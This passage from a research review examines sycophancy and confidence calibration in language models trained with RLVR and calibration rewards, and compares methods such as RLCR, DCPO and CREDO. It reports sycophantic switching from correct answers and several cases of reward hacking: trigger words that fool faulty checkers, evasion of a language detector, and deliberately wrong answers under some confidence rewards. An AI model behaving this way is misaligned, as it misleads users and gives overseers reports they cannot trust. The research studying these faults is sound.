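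Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy at successive training stages in five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, are especially useful here because their developers released a checkpoint after supervised training, another after DPO, and a final model that had also gone through RLVR. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter.

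For each question that a model got right, the researchers measured how firmly it held the answer. The measure is the model's lead, the difference between the log-probabilities of its own answer $\hat{a}$ and a wrong option $x$:

$$\text{lead} = \log p(\hat{a}) - \log p(x)$$

A suggestion changes the answer to $x$ only if it eliminates or reverses the lead. Two models can respond equally strongly to a suggestion but change their answers at different rates because one started with a larger lead. Counting only changed answers would make the model with the larger lead look more resistant to influence.

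The researchers found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model they tested showed it, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Approval-based training therefore cannot be the origin of this kind, although post-training often strengthened it.

The second kind is giving up an answer after the user objects. The three base models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their answers when the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base model did. Even on the 20% of questions where their answers were firmest, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

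Supervised training was enough to produce this second kind. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised checkpoint gave in most often and DPO reduced the rate, the opposite of what we would expect if approval were the main cause. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose after supervised training, rose again after DPO and was highest in the final model, so RLVR did not reduce sycophancy there and may have made it slightly worse. Because the evidence covers only two families and their patterns differ, the effect of RLVR on sycophancy remains unclear.

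The OLMo 2 models' leads also grew at every stage, including the last, but Tülu 3's stayed the same from DPO to the final model. So RLVR doesn't always make token probabilities more extreme, although GRPO did in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

When the user's reply named a wrong alternative, certainty did even less to prevent switching. All the OLMo 2 checkpoints that the researchers could measure switched to the alternative on all of their most certain answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct switched on nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that a model which switches regardless of its certainty is complying with the user rather than weighing evidence. Their summary overgeneralizes by applying this to objections in general, because certainty did reduce the effect of an objection that named no alternative.

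Sycophancy also makes "Are you sure?" a poor test of self-verification. A model that changes its answer may have found an error or may only be deferring to the user. An experimenter can separate the two by also asking "Are you sure?" after correct answers and checking how often the model changes them.

There is less evidence on models that reason at length. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 17 models in which reasoning training made models more resistant to users' views. This suggests an advantage for reasoning models, but comparing released models does not separate the effect of RLVR from the effects of the rest of their training.

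### When the checking program is wrong

Even an impartial checking program can give the wrong reward. It may reject a right answer written in an unexpected format, or accept a faulty program because its tests cover too few cases. Random mistakes of this kind do limited harm. If a checker falsely accepts a share $e_+$ of wrong answers and falsely rejects a share $e_-$ of right ones, the difference between the average rewards for right and wrong answers is

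$$(1 - e_-) - e_+$$

If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.2 on average. The difference is 0.8, down from 1 with a perfect verifier, but training still favours right answers.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the checker's mistakes follow a pattern. The experiments used RLVR to train OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with deliberate faults in the checker. Both models got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect checker.

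| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

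Learning stops early with "Certainly" because the training compares attempts with one another. At the start, a response without the word has about a 20% chance of earning the reward, while a response with the word always earns it. Adding the word is also much easier than improving at arithmetic. Once every attempt contains "Certainly", every attempt scores 1 and all the advantages are zero.

"Certainly" did no further harm because the model could write it and then do the sum correctly. "Python" encouraged the model to write code that it could not run and then invent the output. Egashira and colleagues measured the difference by averaging the advantage that a perfect checker would have given to responses containing a trigger $t$:

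$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of response $y$ under the perfect checker. In further runs with three-token phrases as triggers, phrases common at the start led to collapse if their average was negative and mostly to an early plateau if it was positive.

The checker's overall error rate predicted the harm poorly. A checker that accepted wrong answers in only one direction, either too high or too low, made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted both, but led to worse results. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten prevented most of the early plateaus but not collapse.

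Egashira and colleagues tested small models on an artificial task and did not measure confidence. But a reward model that favours stated confidence makes the same kind of systematic mistake. Adding "Confidence: 9" can raise the reward of a wrong answer, as "Certainly" did, and a model can learn to write it just as easily.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developer intended. Egashira and colleagues treat a checker's systematic acceptance of wrong answers as a special case of reward hacking, but hacking can also occur when the checker rejects correct answers. In one experiment, they used a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to avoid rejection by answering in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

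The programs in Wen and colleagues' main experiment are closer to ordinary use, since tests rarely cover everything a program should do. Rewarding the model for passing two simple tests produced faulty code that also passed the tests human evaluators wrote. The code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

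Reward hacking also affects training in which models learn to judge their own work. If the labels come from a faulty checker, the model learns to predict the checker's verdict, not whether the work is right. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 50 are right, and the checker accepts all the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. A model that predicts the checker perfectly will be certain that 60 programs are right when only 50 are, so its confidence in those 60 is 17 percentage points too high. A calibration test that used the same checker would not reveal the problem, because the model's confidence matches the checker's verdicts exactly.

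### Approval returns through mixed training

Few developers train a reasoning model with checkable rewards alone. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 were trained with DPO before RLVR. DeepSeek-R1's last round of reinforcement learning used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models of human preference for general requests. When a user asks R1 how sure it is, both kinds of training could therefore have shaped its answer.

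The reward itself can also depend on approval. Essays, medical advice and many research questions have no answer that a simple program can check, so developers increasingly use another language model to grade responses, often against a written list of criteria. Egashira and colleagues review several studies in which such graders often accepted wrong answers. One of these studies found that a single token could manipulate the graders.

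A grader that is accurate on a fixed set of answers can still be exploited during training. Egashira and colleagues describe a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning in which model-based graders were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed dataset but easier to exploit, which led to worse results after training. A fixed dataset contains only the mistakes that models made before they began training against that grader.

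It also matters whether the grader has a reference answer. A grader that has one mainly needs to check whether two answers match, while a grader without one has to judge the response itself and may favour confident wording, as the reward models tested by Leng and colleagues did. Training the grader on experts' judgements can help, as Shao and colleagues did with mathematicians' scores for proofs. The reward still depends on human judgement, but the experts carefully assess whether a response is correct instead of choosing the one they prefer.

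### Is self-assessment independent of approval?

The case that verifiable rewards are independent of human approval is strongest when a program also checks the model's assessment of its own answer. Chen and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts, and their models became modestly better at judging solutions. No rater has to find the response persuasive. If the program's checks are accurate, the model gains nothing by sounding surer than it should, and admitting an error can earn a higher reward than hiding it.

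Ordinary RLVR rewards only the answer, so the model's assessment of that answer still depends on habits from earlier training, some of which may come from training on human approval. Removing approval training does not solve the problem either. Damani and colleagues applied RLVR to a base model that had not been trained on approval, and afterwards it was nearly certain of every answer, so its confidence did not help identify its errors.

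Verifiable rewards therefore avoid the distortions of training on human approval for answers that a reliable checker scores, and for confidence only when the reward also covers confidence. How much this helps in practice depends on how much of a model's work can be checked. A model might learn to give honest verdicts on mathematics and do the same for medical advice, or it might return there to the confident style that its approval-based training rewarded. Yao and colleagues' results can't show which, because their study tested neither long-reasoning models nor training that rewards accurate verdicts.

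### What approval does to the baseline

If approval-based training has damaged an instruct model's calibration, a reasoning model can seem well calibrated by comparison even if it isn't good at recognising its own errors.

This is a serious problem for confidence read from token probabilities. In Yao and colleagues' tests, post-training increased the median lead of a model's top answer over its second choice by a factor of about 2 to 20, but accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. The released models gave their own answers a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. A reasoning model that matched its base model's calibration would easily beat such a baseline, even though its training had not improved calibration.

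Stated confidence is different, at least in small models. The Llama model that Leng and colleagues tested was heavily overconfident before RLHF, and ordinary RLHF made little difference. Damani and colleagues' base model was also overconfident. An instruct model's high stated confidence therefore doesn't have to come from training on human approval, so the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested probably don't have lower ECE just because they reversed the effects of RLHF.

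The exception would be an instruct model whose developers asked for confidence during RLHF and scored the replies with a biased reward model. Leng and colleagues showed that this can push stated confidence close to 100%. Developers rarely publish their training prompts in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether this happened. Comparisons could avoid the problem by including the supervised checkpoint from before approval-based training, which is already available for open families such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

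## Can calibration be trained without losing accuracy?

Researchers have trained small models to state much better-calibrated confidence while keeping most or all of the accuracy that RLVR gives them, at least on questions that a program can check. Ordinary RLVR ignores stated confidence, so these methods add a reward that depends on it. With some rewards of this kind, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

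### A reward for honest confidence

A scoring rule assigns a penalty $S(c, z)$ to a stated confidence $c$ when the outcome is $z$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rule is proper if a model whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect the lowest penalty by stating exactly $p$:

$$p\,S(p,1) + (1-p)\,S(p,0) \;\le\; p\,S(c,1) + (1-p)\,S(c,0) \quad \text{for every } c$$

The squared error used in the Brier score, $(c-z)^2$, is a proper scoring rule, unlike the absolute error $|c-z|$. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the expected absolute error is 0.48 if it states 60%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%.

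Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error from RLVR's 0/1 reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

A right answer stated with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one stated with full confidence earns −1. Averaged over the two outcomes, the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

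The last term is zero only when the model states its true chance of success, so doing that maximizes the expected reward. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right.

A model with a 20% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.04 if it reports 20% confidence and about −0.52 if it reports 95%.

### Some penalties reward deliberate mistakes

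Not every proper scoring rule can replace the squared error. The logarithmic score adds $\ln c$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ to the reward for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 20% chance of success then earns

$$0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.8\ln 0.8 \approx -0.30$$

If the model instead writes an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it earns 0. The table gives the expected reward for an honest model under four schemes.

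| Chance of being right | RLVR | RLCR | 0/1 reward plus logarithmic score | Squared error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model trained with the logarithmic score gets more reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest attempt, unless it has at least a 65% chance of being right. When the reward is based on squared error alone, an honest attempt never gets more reward than a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods have this second problem because they rewarded only calibration.

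RLCR avoids the problem because its reward for a right answer is $2c$ higher than for a wrong one stated with the same confidence $c$, and $2c$ is never negative. This depends on how much weight correctness gets. If a right answer were worth only 0.5 before subtracting the squared error, deliberate mistakes would get a higher expected reward than honest attempts whenever the chance of success was below 50%.

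Tan and colleagues call such deliberate mistakes "confidence reward hacking". In their experiments, models trained with vulnerable rewards sometimes learned to make these mistakes selectively on practical datasets, while rewards designed to prevent hacking resisted it.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then its confidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec found can cause overconfidence.

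They also tested leaving the RLVR model unchanged and training a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training data | Test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
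| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | RLVR and classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLVR and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR's accuracy was close to RLVR's, so higher accuracy can't explain the lower ECE. AUROC also rose, so the model did more than lower its confidence by the same amount on every answer. However, RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21.

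The classifier ranked mathematics answers better than RLCR did, with no risk to accuracy. But it did worse on the six other datasets, and it requires running two large models.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the RLVR model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

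The researchers also sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets. Even so, a vote weighted by confidence was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote.

### Does RLCR cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues, who argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training, found a larger loss of accuracy when they tested RLCR on Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a GRPO model that also stated its confidence. RLCR scored 4.2 points lower than GRPO on AIME 2025, but 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on the three easier benchmarks. Over all five, accuracy was 56.5% for RLCR and 57.4% for GRPO.

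The form of the reward could explain why accuracy fell only on the hardest problems. At 10% confidence, a right answer gets a reward only 0.20 higher than a wrong one. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 10% to 50% lowers its reward by 0.24. On hard problems, differences in confidence can therefore affect the training update as much as whether the answer is right. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the AIME sets are small.

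Other teams have since repeated the comparison. Fan, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026) and Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, and Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*, 2026) used three models. Each row below compares RLVR and RLCR within one study, but the tests differ between studies.

| Study | Model | Test | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR | ECE, RLVR → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
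| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 |
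| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Programming | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 |

ECE improved in every comparison. Accuracy fell in eight of the nine, but by more than 3 points only for the distilled Llama model. Many of the individual differences could be noise. Even the losses that Fan and colleagues measured over three training runs are a little under two standard errors. Together, though, the results suggest that RLCR usually lowers accuracy slightly.

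### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues designed DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) to avoid that loss of accuracy. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The 0/1 reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward updates only the confidence tokens. The model therefore can't get a better calibration reward by giving a worse answer, although both updates change the same parameters.

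The confidence reward compares the stated confidence with a target $T$:

$$R_c = -|c - T|, \qquad T = \lambda\,\bar{z} + (1-\lambda)\,z$$

$\bar{z}$ is the share of sampled attempts at the question that were right, and $\lambda$ sets how much that share counts in the target. If six of eight attempts are right and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one. Including the share makes the target less random than a 0 or 1 based on a single attempt.

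The absolute error rewards the wrong confidence here too. In this example, a model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones should state 75%, but it gets the most reward by stating 87.5%, because three quarters of the targets have that value. A squared error would have favoured 75%.

In the experiments, DCPO still improved calibration considerably. These are averages over the five mathematics benchmarks, with stated confidence throughout.

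| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO with group accuracy as the only target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO with each attempt's own result as the only target | 58.7% | 0.138 |

DCPO was about as accurate as GRPO in the runs where Ma and colleagues read confidence from token probabilities (60.4%). Its ECE was only slightly lower than RLCR's, so its main advantage over RLCR was accuracy. Results were similar on three programming benchmarks, where accuracy averaged 51.5% for DCPO, 51.4% for GRPO and 48.2% for RLCR.

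Two other teams confirmed that DCPO preserves accuracy on Qwen3-8B, but only one confirmed that it improves calibration. Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.122 for DCPO on mathematics, compared with 0.315 for RLVR. Fan and colleagues measured 0.217 for DCPO, slightly worse than the 0.199 for their GRPO model. They prompted every model to analyse its uncertainty first, which may have made the GRPO model less overconfident.

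A high AUROC can come from recognising hard questions, as with probes of hidden states. When DCPO used group accuracy as its only target, right and wrong attempts at the same question had the same target. AUROC on MATH-500 was still 0.874, slightly higher than full DCPO's 0.861. Full DCPO did better on the two AIME sets, so including each attempt's own result may help on harder problems.

### Why stated confidence clusters on a few values

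Even after calibration training, models tend to use only a few confidence values. Fan and colleagues measure this with the number of effective levels, $1/\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the share of answers with confidence $v$. A model that states 90% half the time and 80% the other half has two effective levels. Models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO all had fewer than ten.

Clustering makes the confidence scores less useful for selecting answers. On the programming tests, the DCPO model gave about half of its answers its highest confidence score, so a user who wanted only the most reliable quarter could not use the scores to identify them.

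Token probabilities contain some of the detail missing from a model's written confidence. If a model writes 0.9 but also gave 0.6 a substantial probability, the written number doesn't reflect that doubt. When Fan and colleagues averaged over the digits the GRPO model might have written, its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training, though its ECE barely changed.

Wang and colleagues trace the clustering to the model's habits before reinforcement learning. They sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, so it rarely gets a chance to reinforce low values. For a confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, they show that the strength of the update is

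$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that value and $\bar{u}$ is the model's average reward.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right, but outputs a confidence of 95% in 98% of its attempts and 20% in the rest. The update towards 20% is about one thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model output each value half the time. In a group of eight attempts, there is only a 15% chance that the calibrated value, 20%, appears.

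Wang and colleagues use this to explain why RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE during training without raising its AUROC. The model had mostly moved from one set of common confidence values to another. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues proposed a method called CREDO, in which the model doesn't write a number at all. They add two special tokens to the vocabulary, $H$ for high confidence and $L$ for low, and calculate confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to them after its answer:

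$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H) + \pi(L)}$$

This confidence score can take any value between 0 and 1, and the same text always gives the same score. It is also a smooth function of the model's parameters, so gradient descent can directly reduce the calibration error without the model first having to sample a better number.

CREDO uses the same kind of target as DCPO, giving equal weight to group accuracy and the attempt's own result, but with a squared error. The mixed target introduces a bias, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model solves a question half the time and can tell that one attempt is wrong. With eight attempts per question, CREDO trains the model toward a confidence of about 22% for that attempt, not 0%.

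CREDO also uses the model's confidence when training its answers, giving more weight to attempts whose results differ most from that confidence, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on seven mathematics test sets, from one training run per method.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
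| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| CREDO without the extra weighting | 72.1% | 0.122 | 0.904 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

Without the extra weighting, CREDO was about as accurate as GRPO and better calibrated. So calibration training did not reduce accuracy in this run, and most of CREDO's accuracy gain came from the weighting.

The separate predictor was almost as well calibrated as CREDO, although the reward for answers did not depend on confidence. Much of the improvement is therefore possible without changing how the model learns to solve problems. However, predictors trained afterwards can fail on unfamiliar subjects. One that Lee and Lee trained for a Qwen3-8B RLVR model had an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics but 0.57 on other subjects.

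CREDO's finer scale is useful for deciding which answers to trust. Counting only the 80% of mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 96.2% of CREDO's were right over three training runs, compared with 94.1% for DCPO and 91.5% for GRPO. But confidence appears in the text only as "high" or "low", so users can see the exact value only if the developer gives them access to it.

### A supervised start

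Wang and colleagues keep written confidence scores but, before reinforcement learning, teach the model to use a wider range of them. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one.

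The model solved many questions on every attempt or on none, so 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore selected equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learned to state confidence from all the selected answers but learned reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it would not imitate mistakes.

They tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks from other areas.

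| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
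| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried, with no loss in average accuracy. Outside mathematics, the supervised stage alone reduced the original model's AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, and reinforcement learning was needed to make the confidence scores more informative.

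Supervised training before reinforcement learning can also reduce accuracy. Before applying RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy outside mathematics fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it knew. CalibSFT trains the model on its own responses, which may explain why it avoided this drop.

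### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee start from RLCR's reward but ask the model for two numbers, its confidence $c$ in the answer and its confidence $r$ in the reasoning. They then subtract a second penalty:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2 - \begin{cases} \lambda_{+}\,(c-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_{-}\,r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ set the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the two numbers closer together for right answers and pushes down confidence in the reasoning behind wrong ones.

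With the extra penalty, a model no longer maximises its reward by stating its true chance of success. If both weights are 0.5 and the model has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states about 44% confidence in the answer and 22% in the reasoning. The reward therefore favours slight underconfidence, which can reduce ECE on unfamiliar subjects, where models tend to be overconfident.

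| Model | Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost on Qwen2.5-7B and more than half of it on the Llama model. ECE on other subjects improved for all three models, but AUROC improved only for Qwen3-8B. For the other two, the ECE gain may come mainly from lower confidence overall rather than better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

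### Beyond checkable answers and small models

All these methods require checking during training whether an answer is right, which a program can't do for most open-ended tasks. Fan and colleagues suggest using reward models for those tasks, but a reward model that scores confident wording higher could bring back the overconfidence.

Most tests of transfer use questions with short answers or runnable programs. They show that calibration transfers to some extent. When Fan and colleagues trained models on programming and tested them on mathematics, ECE was 0.117 for CREDO, 0.170 for RLCR and 0.335 for GRPO. But training that calibrates a model's confidence in its code or trivia answers may not calibrate its confidence in a legal argument. Fan and colleagues cite one method, LoVeC, that trains stated confidence in long-form text.

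The models in these comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters. Some experiments also kept the reasoning short. Ma and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, and Damani and colleagues limited training responses to 1,536 tokens on HotpotQA and 4,096 on mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 is much larger, but Shao and colleagues did not test whether rewarding self-assessment reduced its accuracy in writing proofs.
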